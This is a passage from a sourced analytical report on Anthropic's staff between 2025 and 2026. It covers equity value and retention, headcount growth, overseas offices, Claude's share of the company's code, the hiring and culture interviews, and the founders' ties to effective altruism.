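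According to the prospectus, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise on 30 June 2026, and $50.1 billion of that had vested. The remaining $48.1 billion, which depended on conditions the holders had yet to meet, gives an idea of how much staff stood to lose in total. It averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there three months later, though the distribution is certainly very uneven and the total excludes restricted stock units.

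The rising share price also complicates Amodei's argument about fairness, because how much employees gain from their shares depends on when they received them, even though Anthropic's system prevents individual bargaining. If two engineers at the same level received grants of equal value, one in March 2025 and the other in May 2026, the first would have almost sixteen times as many shares, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued. That gap is bigger than the tenfold difference Amodei objected to. Tiền Phong reported the views of Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies. He thought a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 had probably done much better than a senior one who joined in early 2026.

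#### Were Meta's offers different?

The people who refused Meta's offers in 2025 seemed to have a financial reason to leave Anthropic. At the March 2025 valuation, $100 million in unvested shares would have been about 0.16% of the company. Probably few people outside the earliest staff had that much left to vest. Anyone else who refused an offer of that size was giving up a large and fairly certain sum.

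But employees could also see how quickly the business was growing. Amodei said in the same interview that revenue had increased tenfold each year. A researcher who thought that would continue could reasonably expect her shares to rise a great deal too. By May 2026, about 0.01% of the company was worth $100 million. She would have kept her vested shares if she had left for Meta, so only her unvested shares should count in a comparison with Meta's offer, and Meta could have offered to replace those. Some people probably refused out of conviction, but outsiders can't tell how many without knowing who they were, what shares they held and what they were offered.

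An early employee with tens of millions of dollars in vested shares, however, has little need for more, so if she stays, she probably likes the work or believes in it. Staying is much weaker evidence of either for someone who joined in 2025 and has yet to earn most of her fortune. According to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*, Amodei has come to worry that some newcomers are there for the money.

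### Turnover by late 2026

SignalFire published no new retention rates for individual AI companies in its next annual report, but it estimated that about 9% of engineers leave large technology companies each year (SignalFire, 2026). This is not comparable to the 10.6% yearly loss implied by Anthropic's older figure, because the 9% includes engineers who have been in their jobs for many years and seldom move, while Anthropic's figure covers only people's first two years. The 9% also covers Meta, even though Meta's own two-year figure implies a yearly loss of 20%.

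The 80% figure still circulates, for example in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, but it describes a much smaller company. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four-fifths of the later workforce had been there for less than two years. It is too early to calculate their two-year retention rate.

Benson said in November 2026 that very few people leave Anthropic. He attributed this entirely to money, saying employees had long been able to see that the company was taking off and understood what they would lose financially by leaving. He works in share ownership, so he may notice that motive more readily than others. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of the prospectus, reports that the founders gave investors a different account, saying that devotion to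 the mission helps attract talented people. The prospectus also warns that losing senior staff could damage the culture.

Some people did leave just before the listing. Wu moved to OpenAI about three weeks before Anthropic's first day of trading on 19 November. She would normally have kept her vested shares, and OpenAI may have compensated her for the rest, so her departure does not prove that she was indifferent to money. Coxon gave up his equity, but after four months he had less time invested than a colleague halfway through a four-year grant.

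The listing made shares easier to sell. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. These limits also apply to some former employees, so they delay sales without giving anyone a reason to stay. Unvested shares still give employees a reason to stay, but only while the price holds up. If it fell sharply, employees would forfeit much less money by leaving, so staying would be better evidence of commitment than it was while the price was rising.

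## 2025 and 2026: growth from 940 to 5,300 employees

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to prospectus figures in IBTimes UK and in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. On that date, seven weeks before the company's shares began trading, most of its employees had worked there for less than a year.

### The headcount series

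IBTimes UK also reported, citing the prospectus, that headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025. The Information, the best source for 2023, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of that year to 300 near its end. OpenAI roughly doubled over the same period, from 375 employees in February to 770.

An official form supports the figures for 2024. The Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025), which Anthropic files for its American retirement savings plan, shows that active participants rose from 273 to 870 during 2024. The plan excludes staff abroad, of whom probably about 65 were in Europe. Anthropic (2025) said in November 2025 that its workforce in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had tripled in a year, and Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich*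 (2025) put the European total at nearly 200. Adding 65 to 870 gives 935, which is close to the prospectus figure. The close match is partly luck, but it makes a large error unlikely.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs publishes quarterly estimates, which the table shows beside the other figures.

| Date | Employees | Source | Revelio Labs' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 7 | The New Indian Express | |
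| April 2022 | about 40 | SiliconANGLE | |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | 447 |
| July 2023 | 160 | Roose | 554 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | The Information | 729 |
| November 2024 | about 950 | Dario Amodei, in Contrary Research | |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | Prospectus, in IBTimes UK | 1,341 |
| September 2025 | about 1,960 | Calculated from growth rate in IBTimes UK | 2,467 |
| May 2026 | around 3,000 | The Information | |
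| June 2026 | | | 4,747 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Prospectus, in IBTimes UK | |

Published figures for Anthropic's headcount in late spring 2026 range from around 3,000 to nearly 4,800. The lower figure comes from an organisation chart that The Information last updated on 18 May, and it was probably a couple of months old. If Anthropic grew steadily between September 2025 and September 2026, it passed 3,000 employees in early March and had about 3,700 by 18 May.

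Revelio Labs' estimates, by contrast, are too high, by about 360 to 510 people wherever another count exists. The error stayed roughly the same size while the company grew more than twentyfold, so Revelio may be counting a fairly stable group of people who are not employees. For example, it places 172 people in Africa, where Anthropic had announced no offices by May 2026, and gives a median salary of $14,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $222,000 in North America. Some of the people in this group may be contractors, and others may have named Anthropic in an online profile without working for it. Subtracting the usual error from the June estimate leaves about 4,300 employees, which fits fairly well with 5,300 three months later.

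Revelio's estimates of change are much more accurate than its totals. It estimates that Anthropic added 612 people during 2024, close to the 640 or so that the other counts imply.

### New staff and an inherited culture

Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, doubling about every eight and a half months. At least 4,360 of the 5,300 employees, or 82%, joined after 2024. The true share must be higher, because some of the original 940 have left. If they left at the yearly rate of 10.6% implied by SignalFire's older figures, about 770 would remain and newcomers would make up 85% of staff.

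In the last twelve months of this period, Anthropic's workforce grew by about 13 people per working day. At most 300 of its employees in September 2026, fewer than 6%, had been there at the end of 2023. The forty or so colleagues Ivan Vendrov remembers would make up less than 1% of the September 2026 workforce.

Recent hires have made up most of Anthropic's staff for most of its history. At least 72% of the people employed there at the end of 2023 had joined that year. The equivalent share was 68% at the end of 2024 and 63% in September 2026. Relative to its size, the company took in more new people in 2023 than it does now, so anyone who argues that growth since 2024 has diluted the culture has to explain why the faster growth in 2023 had not already done so.

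In 2023, 85 employees had to show 215 new ones how the company worked, and the seven founders could plausibly have got to know all of them. In the year to September 2026, 1,960 employees had to do the same for another 3,340, and more than half of those 1,960 had been there for less than nine months when the year began. A recruit in 2026 therefore probably learned the company's habits from someone who had only just learned them and who may never have worked closely with a founder.

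The newcomers may care about safety just as much, and many may have applied because of it. Jared Kaplan said in 2023 that some of the early staff became worried only after they arrived. If people pick up that concern from colleagues, a company growing this fast has to depend more on whom it hires and what its leaders write down, because a smaller proportion of its employees have daily contact with long-serving staff.

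In November 2024, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its recruitment to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, adding that the company had concentrated on senior people from top companies and on theoretical physicists who learn fast. He was concerned with ability and did not mention commitment to the mission. The headcount of about 940 at the end of that year is consistent with a slowdown, but it must have been short, since the headcount doubled over the next nine months.

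### Offices abroad

By September 2025 Anthropic had three European offices, in London, Dublin and Zurich. Dublin was the headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Anthropic described the Zurich office as "research-focused". The company also announced more than 100 new jobs, mostly in London and Dublin.

The new jobs were part of a plan to triple Anthropic's international workforce that year and make its applied AI team five times as large, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Applied AI staff work directly with customers. In India, for instance, they help companies design, build and expand products that run on Claude, according to NE Herald's *India's AI boom gets bigger as Anthropic launches Bengaluru office*.

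Anthropic opened its first Asian office, in Tokyo, in October 2025, according to Capacity's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office to build strong AI partnerships* (2026). That same month it announced plans for an office in Bengaluru, which opened on 16 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Capacity reported that Anthropic would hire local people there for a broad range of jobs. A few weeks later Anthropic said it would open an office in Sydney, its fourth in the Asia-Pacific region alongside Tokyo, Bengaluru and Seoul.

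Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich on 7 November 2025 as centres for commercial growth, policy work and partnerships. Milan followed in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) called it the company's sixth European office and said the team there works with Italian companies and software developers.

Anthropic's own lists of offices seem to include some that had not yet opened. In the November announcement, Anthropic described Bengaluru as a recent opening, three months before the office officially opened. It also said it had offices in 12 cities, but the cities it named total 12 only if they include Paris and Munich, where offices were still planned.

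Zurich is the only foreign office that these announcements describe mainly as a research site. The other offices may well employ researchers too, since Anthropic said its European workforce would cover every part of the business, including research, engineering, sales and operations. But nearly all the reasons it gave for expanding were about customers.

It is hard to tell whether the company met its targets. The tripling it reported for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in November 2025 covered the previous twelve months, so most of that growth probably came before the September plan. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) still described the tripling of international staff as a plan. London alone then had about 200 employees, as many as all of Europe had six months earlier. Chris Ciauri, who runs the international business, said a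 new London office would have 800.

Revelio Labs estimated that Anthropic had about 560 employees in Europe in June 2026, almost three times the November figure. Revelio tends to overcount, so the actual number is probably lower. None of these reports gives the size of the applied AI team before or after the plan, so outsiders cannot check whether it grew fivefold.

### Staff by function

The share of Anthropic employees who work on safety does not appear in the company's office announcements, press accounts of the prospectus or Revelio's estimates. That figure would be direct evidence about the company's safety identity.

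Revelio assigns 36.3% of the staff to sales and marketing, 34.5% to finance and operations, and 29.1% to engineering. It has no category for research, so it must have put Anthropic's researchers under one of these headings or left them out. Its total also includes several hundred people who may not work for the company. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic divides its staff, and they don't show how many employees work on safety.

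To remain the same share of the company, safety staff would have had to grow to 5.6 times their 2024 number by September 2026, so a group of 100 would have needed about 560 people. If the field is about as small as Olson estimated, there weren't enough experienced specialists to hire. The share of staff doing alignment research has probably fallen, unless Anthropic trained many newcomers to do it. The safety share might not have fallen under a broader definition that included security engineers and the people who detect misuse. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of safety staff and the definition it uses to count them.

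### Work done by Claude

Headcount has also become a poorer guide to how much work Anthropic can do, because Claude now writes most of the company's code. Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in Mint. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Earlier in the year, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of production code and that each engineer's output was eight times its 2021 to 2024 level.

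The 45-fold increase is hard to interpret. If Claude wrote 90% of that code, the remaining 10% would still be 4.5 times the average engineer's total contribution in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing several times as much as before, so the 45-fold and 90% figures probably measure different things. More code also doesn't necessarily mean a better product, since some of it may be experiments or small internal tools that nobody would have bothered to build before.

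Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. thezvi noted that revenue over the twelve months to September was $35 billion. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 employees to bring in that much. The published $6.6 million figure understates the change because it divides a whole year's revenue by the headcount at the end of the year. Dividing by the average headcount, about 3,400 if growth was steady, gives more than $10 million per employee.

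Claude's coding can explain only part of Anthropic's high revenue per employee. The company also spends heavily on computing power, which lets it serve many more customers without adding staff in proportion. Computing makes up most of the $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases that Mint reported from the prospectus. Revenue per employee would therefore be high even if people wrote all the code.

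The company has kept hiring despite its use of Claude. Revelio counted 954 open job postings in 2026, up from 656 a year earlier. The company needs people for its offices, data centres and large customers, and engineers who produce more code may allow it to attempt more projects.

That could change if Anthropic succeeds in what thezvi called its core business plan, "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve AI systems. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Leaders have a reason to listen to their researchers while they need them to build models, and automation could weaken that reason. For now, automation may have the opposite effect, because each engineer is responsible for far more code and losing one would do more harm.

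### Mentoring and teamwork

Claude has also changed how Anthropic's engineers deal with one another. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and that December it published the results in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Many people now first asked Claude the questions they would once have asked a colleague. One employee estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions went to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less than before but still went to them for the remaining 20%, which they called crucial.

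About half of those interviewed said collaboration within their team had not changed. One engineer still met colleagues to share context and choose a direction, and expected this to continue. Others worked with Claude far more than with any person. Some of them were glad not to take up colleagues' time, but one disliked how often people responded to questions with "have you asked Claude?" Claude sometimes brought people together too. One engineer said that a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could now be done in a couple of hours, with colleagues there to comment.

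Several people mentioned Claude's effect on mentoring. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. If that is typical, Claude makes it easier for Anthropic to absorb thousands of recruits, because newcomers can learn the codebase without taking much of their colleagues' time. But they may also miss things that senior engineers would have mentioned while answering questions about code, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design or what worries people about the next model. The study did not examine whether new staff still learn such things.

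The respondents may not be typical of Anthropic's engineers. Just over half answered a general invitation on Slack, and the rest came from a group the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, so employees may have been reluctant to criticise the company's main product, which makes their admissions of loneliness and regret more convincing.

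Anthropic said it was discussing with staff and leaders how to bring teams together and support professional development. The company had fewer than 2,000 employees at the time of the survey. More than 3,300 people have joined since, and the Claude models they can consult are much more capable than the ones the survey respondents described.

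## 2025 and 2026: how candidates are interviewed and selected

Because so many of Anthropic's staff are recent recruits, its culture now depends heavily on whom it hires. Anthropic tests whether candidates can do the job and whether they share its aims. It has good evidence about how well some of its skill tests work, but it is much harder to tell whether an interview can identify people's motives.

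### From application to offer

Applicants send a résumé and answer the question "Why Anthropic?" The Undercover Recruiter's *How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027* lists the next stages as a call with a recruiter, a skills assessment, a call with the hiring manager and a final round of several online interviews, one of them about values. Reference checks and team matching come last. The number of interviews varies. An anonymous candidate on Exponent, an interview-coaching site, described four interviews followed by a three-part final panel.

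Candidates for technical jobs write code in a shared online tool and may look things up. Interviews for other jobs are conversations about how the candidate thinks through problems and what attracts them to the work, according to *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers page in November 2026. Candidates for both kinds of job can expect questions about their motives, and Exponent says every interviewer asks "Why Anthropic?"

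Anthropic's careers page does not mention reference checks, and reaching that stage does not guarantee an offer. An anonymous Glassdoor reviewer reported reaching it after six interviews, hearing nothing for 12 days and then learning that Anthropic had chosen someone else. The company does not give feedback on interviews. Rejected applicants can normally reapply after 12 months.

Successful candidates receive a standard offer, which Axios reported they cannot negotiate. This is consistent with the fixed levels that Dario Amodei defended during Meta's recruiting drive. Candidates may take their time to decide and finish interviewing elsewhere first.

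### Skills, degrees and the fellowship

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned it. It encourages them to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or work on open-source software at the top of their résumés. About half of the technical staff have PhDs, about half arrived with no experience in machine learning, and some employees never went to college. Engineers also do research and are often first authors on the company's papers.

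These figures show that a doctorate is not required, but it may still help, since half is a very high proportion of PhDs for any employer. The figures may also be out of date, because Anthropic's careers page of July 2025, *Join the team making AI safe*, gave the same proportions when the company had fewer than half as many employees. Some jobs still list formal education among their requirements. *Technical Recruiter*, Simplify's copy of an Anthropic job advertisement, asks for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience.

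The Anthropic Fellows program is another way in for people without the usual credentials. Anthropic began it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows now spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company and aim to publish the result. They don't need a PhD, published papers or machine-learning experience, but they do need strong Python skills, according to USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school. The University of Chicago lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing.

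More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025. According to Anthropic, over 65% of them have published work from it, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Both rates were higher for the first group, but some recent fellows may not have had time to finish a paper. If the 35% rate holds for all 200, about 70 fellows have joined Anthropic's safety staff, a substantial number in such a small field. Some fellows work outside safety in the narrow sense, because the program's five tracks now include reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy.

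The fellowship is also a long work sample. A mentor can watch how a fellow chooses a problem, responds to criticism and handles a disappointing result, which reveals more about character than an hour of questions. But each fellow's stipend and computing cost about $125,000, not counting the mentor's time, and Anthropic hired thousands of people in 2026. Most of them had to show their skills and motives in a few interviews and tests.

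### Rules on using AI

In early 2025 Anthropic, which sells an AI chatbot, told applicants on its application forms "please do not use AI assistants during the application process", according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2025) noted in February that many other employers also disliked AI-written applications. In May a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic wanted to assess candidates' "genuine interest and motivations".

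Anthropic relaxed the rule in July. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, dated the original ban to May, but the February coverage shows it was older. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants write the first draft of their résumés and answers themselves and may then use Claude to refine them. They may also use Claude to practise for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says so. Anthropic sometimes allows this, and the candidate on Exponent used the company's model during an interview.

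The new rules are easier to enforce, and they suit a company whose employees use Claude all day. But they make the written answer to "Why Anthropic?" weaker evidence of sincerity, since applicants can now have Claude polish it. Anthropic also suggests that applicants ask Claude what the company values in candidates. Recruiters use Claude to develop interview questions, transcribe interviews and find people to approach, but the company says it does not let Claude make hiring decisions.

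#### A test that Claude learned to pass

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes Hume's attempts to keep a hiring test for performance engineers ahead of Claude. These engineers make code run faster on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In November 2023 Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, asked for applicants on Twitter. He got more promising ones than his colleagues could interview, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

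Candidates for performance engineering jobs had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. The program did one thing at a time, and they had to rewrite it so that parts of the chip worked in parallel. They could use AI, as they would at work. One early candidate scored far above the rest, and soon after joining he found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers. Several of the best came straight from undergraduate study, which is good evidence that the company will hire people with little work experience.

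By May 2025 more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume started a second version of the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time to two hours. This worked for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the passing score in under an hour and stopped, as though no further improvement were possible. When Hume gave it the achievable score, it found the necessary trick and matched the best human result within the two hours.

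Some colleagues wanted to ban AI from the test. Hume refused, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because he thought people should be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But people usually spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so they would always have been trying to catch up with Claude.

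Hume next adapted one of the hardest problems he had solved at Anthropic. Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He finally chose programming puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, unlike most of the code Claude had learned from. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and early candidates' scores matched the quality of their past work. Hume regretted that the puzzles resembled the real job much less than the original test had. Anthropic has since released considerably stronger models, so this version may not have lasted either.

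Hume could tell when his test stopped working by running Claude on it and comparing people's scores with their work, but interviewers who test values have no similar check.

### The published values

Anthropic publishes seven values, which it describes as principles for how employees treat each other and the mission.

| Value | What an employee should do |
|---|---|
| Act for the global good | Choose what will benefit humanity most in the long run, and be bold about it |
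| Hold light and shade | Keep in mind both the unprecedented risks of AI and its unprecedented benefits |
| Be good to our users | Be generous to customers, policymakers, colleagues and anyone else the company affects |
| Ignite a race to the top on safety | Treat safety and security as a shared responsibility, and set a standard that rivals have to match |
| Do the simple thing that works | Try the simplest solution first and improve it, without trying to impress people with clever methods |
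| Be helpful, honest, and harmless | Speak kindly and directly, assume good intentions, repair relationships and do urgent work whatever one's role |
| Put the mission first | Let the mission settle decisions, and take personal responsibility for its success |

Some of these are ordinary workplace virtues, such as preferring simple solutions, but others could conflict. Someone who wants to be bold for humanity's sake may want to release a model that a more cautious colleague considers harmful. The mission is supposed to settle such disputes, but both colleagues could sincerely claim to serve it.

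All seven were worded the same in July 2025 and November 2026, but the heading of the careers page changed from "Join the team making AI safe" to "Shape how AI meets the world". The newer heading may appeal to a wider range of applicants, including those who have never thought much about safety.

### The culture interview

Daniela Amodei said in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024) that Anthropic had held a culture interview "since day one". She advised other founders to define their values with practical examples and assess candidates against them as objectively as possible. Otherwise, she warned, interviewers go by "vibes" and hire people who resemble themselves. In an interview quoted in Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*, she said the company also looks for kindness, curiosity and skill with people.

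In August 2026 Axios described the interview in more detail. An employee nominated for the task interviews every candidate. Candidates must describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant, who spoke anonymously, also recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script.

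Someone on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, reported telling an interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They wanted to do good and stay ethical "while building a sustaining business", and thought the interviewer disliked this answer. Axios did not report whether they got the job. The answer seems compatible with the mission, since most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, even through a decision they agreed with.

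Two former employees told Axios that the question had not previously been part of the interview, but other posts on Blind indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic added the question after the two employees' time there. This would not contradict Daniela Amodei, who was talking about the interview as a whole. It would mean the company began asking directly about money as its shares were becoming very valuable.

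Failing the interview nearly ends an applicant's chances, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek. Bloomberg said candidates found the interview more like therapy and did not always expect so many questions about how they felt about past decisions.

### Recruits who come for the money

Anthropic has good reason to ask candidates about money. In early August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Dario Amodei had expressed concern about new people joining for money rather than the mission. Three weeks later, Axios' account of the culture interview repeated the claim, again citing an unnamed source, who may have been the same person.

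Critics quickly pointed out that Amodei's own company pays the most, The Next Web reported. They have a point, but high pay is why he would have a problem with applicants who only want to get rich. If Anthropic offered less, it would attract fewer of them, but it would probably also lose engineers who care about safety and can earn far more at a rival.

Amodei also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. Presumably he hopes to start a race to the top in recruitment, in which rivals that keep losing people over safety take it more seriously. But if recruits honestly answered that Anthropic's shares looked more valuable, their answers would give rivals a reason to raise pay rather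 than improve safety.

### Can an interview detect motives?

How well the culture interview works depends heavily on the candidates who are good at pretending, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people reach the interview, of whom 300 are driven by the mission and 700 mainly want money or status. The interviewers pass 95% of the first group, or 285 people.

| Interview result | Mission-driven people who pass | Others who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
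|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 20% of the others pass | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Coaching raises this to 60% | 285 | 420 | 40% |

If 20% of candidates who aren't mission-driven pass the interview, it more than doubles the share of mission-driven people among those admitted. If coaching raises that pass rate to 60%, most of the benefit disappears, even though the interviewers recognise genuine commitment as well as before. They might not notice any change, because every mission-driven candidate they used to admit still gets in.

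The mix of applicants matters just as much. If Anthropic's wealth attracted so many people seeking money that only 10% of applicants were mission-driven, the mission-driven share of those who passed would fall to about 35% without coaching and about 15% with it. The company could therefore keep its interview as strict as it was in 2023 and still hire a less committed workforce.

Coaching is common among applicants, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what percentage use it. Bloomberg put average spending among those who pay for it at $4,600. According to The Decoder, some coaches are current OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work anonymously. Aline Lerner, who founded a coaching company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars made sense if it raised a person's salary by $200,000. Some of the money pays for technical interview practice, and people who care about the mission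 hire coaches too.

Candidates can prepare for the culture interview. IGotAnOffer, another coaching site, collected questions that candidates had reported on Glassdoor and sorted them into five types. Exponent warns that candidates often fail because they prepare only positive stories, so those who follow its advice may also rehearse a story about something they regret.

The answer to the stock question is especially easy to fake, because saying yes commits a candidate to nothing. Someone who wants the shares can claim they would happily lose them, and may do better than an honest candidate who admits to mixed feelings. Asking about a real moral quandary is better, because the interviewer can press for details. Letting interviewers depart from the suggested questions also makes answers harder to rehearse, but it makes interviewers' judgements less consistent, which brings back some of the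 "vibes" that Daniela Amodei wanted to avoid.

Having several interviewers ask "Why Anthropic?" doesn't help much either, because a candidate with one convincing story can tell it to all of them. Evidence of financial sacrifice is more reliable, such as having taken a large pay cut to work on safety, or agreeing to give away equity, as a recruiter invited Vendrov to do in 2022. A former colleague could also describe how a candidate behaved when principles and money conflicted, so reference checks may be more useful than they look.

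Even an interview that liars can pass has some value, because candidates learn that Anthropic might one day sacrifice their shares for safety. Those who find this unacceptable can look elsewhere, and those who join anyway will find it harder to complain if it happens. Dividing applicants into two groups also exaggerates the problem, because many people want both to do good and to become rich. An interview also can't identify people who will start to worry about AI only after they join, like the early staff Jared Kaplan described.

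### Losing people who disagree

A stricter interview might keep out more fortune-seekers, but it could also exclude people who would challenge the company's leaders. However, Bloomberg's reporter said interviewers want candidates who think differently and push back, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company. The process has admitted some severe critics, including Joe Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon.

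But Carlsmith and Coxon both think building advanced AI is extremely dangerous. Someone who thinks those fears are exaggerated, or an engineer who simply thinks the technology is cool, may find the interview much harder. Such people might be bad at preserving the safety identity, but they could still be useful in an argument, for instance by asking for better evidence that a safeguard works.

Anthropic's published values also pose a problem because they include a disputed theory, the race to the top. People can care deeply about safety and still doubt that theory. If interviewers treated belief in it as part of a commitment to safety, they would turn away people who share Percy Liang's objection to Anthropic's strategy, an objection the company particularly needs to hear. Another value, assuming good intentions, makes disagreements more pleasant, but it could discourage employees from speaking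 up when they suspect a leader is acting in bad faith.

Interviews could greatly reduce dissent even if each hiring decision looked reasonable. Suppose 10% of applicants would openly oppose a decision they thought dangerous, and interviewers pass 40% of them but 80% of everyone else. Dissenters would make up about 5% of those who pass. A team of twenty would have one dissenter instead of two, and objecting alone is much harder. Interviewers have generally passed one of these interviews themselves, so over several years of fast hiring they could unintentionally narrow the range of opinion.

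## 2025 and 2026: effective altruism among staff and the company's distance from it

Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, but the company's leaders now say they don't belong to the movement. Some effective altruists call this evasive. Allies of President Trump describe Dario Amodei as one of the movement's founding fathers.

### How effective altruists came to worry about AI

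In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the effective altruism movement to Singer. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with the money they receive. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least 10% of their income throughout their working lives. It began with 23 people and now has almost 11,500 signatories in 120 countries, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

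Giving What We Can's original pledge was to fight poverty in developing countries. In 2014 the organization reworded it to cover improving the lives of others, so members could also give to animal welfare or catastrophic risk work.

Comparing causes by the expected number of lives saved can easily favor AI safety. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022) reported that members had given $8.6 million to a malaria charity, enough by GiveWell's estimates to save about 2,000 lives. If the same sum spent on AI safety lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save on average 8,000 of the about eight billion people alive, four times as many. Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, would put the benefit far higher. But nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure, and if the true figure were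 a hundred times smaller, the malaria charity would save more of the people alive today.

Effective altruists also thought that few people were working on the problem, so each extra researcher or dollar might make a large difference. Rationalism, a related online movement, reinforced the concern. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, began arguing in the 2000s that an AI far smarter than people might kill everyone.

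Sam Bankman-Fried badly damaged the movement's reputation. According to Fortune (2022), MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and pitched "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried became one of the movement's main funders. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, billions of dollars he had earmarked for good causes vanished, and Kahn (2022) wrote that the failure cast doubt on the philosophy behind the giving. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud, and Giving What We Can removed him from its public list.

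FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

### Ties among founders and staff

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the 10% pledge, in 2010, while still a student, according to Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!*. That year he also wrote a guest post for GiveWell about choosing a charity for a $10,000 donation. He first leaned towards a group working on tuberculosis in adults, because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. The money went to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) found this way of valuing lives alienating, but it is how effective altruists typically reason.

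Jared Kaplan shared the interest. According to KSL, he recalled that he and Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing how to investigate which charities could do the most good.

Karnofsky co-founded two of the movement's main institutions, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Joe Carlsmith later worked. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is married to Daniela Amodei. Their 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism", according to Shultz. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025 as a member of technical staff. He then led the Responsible Scaling Policy revision published in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That revision dropped the company's promise to pause.

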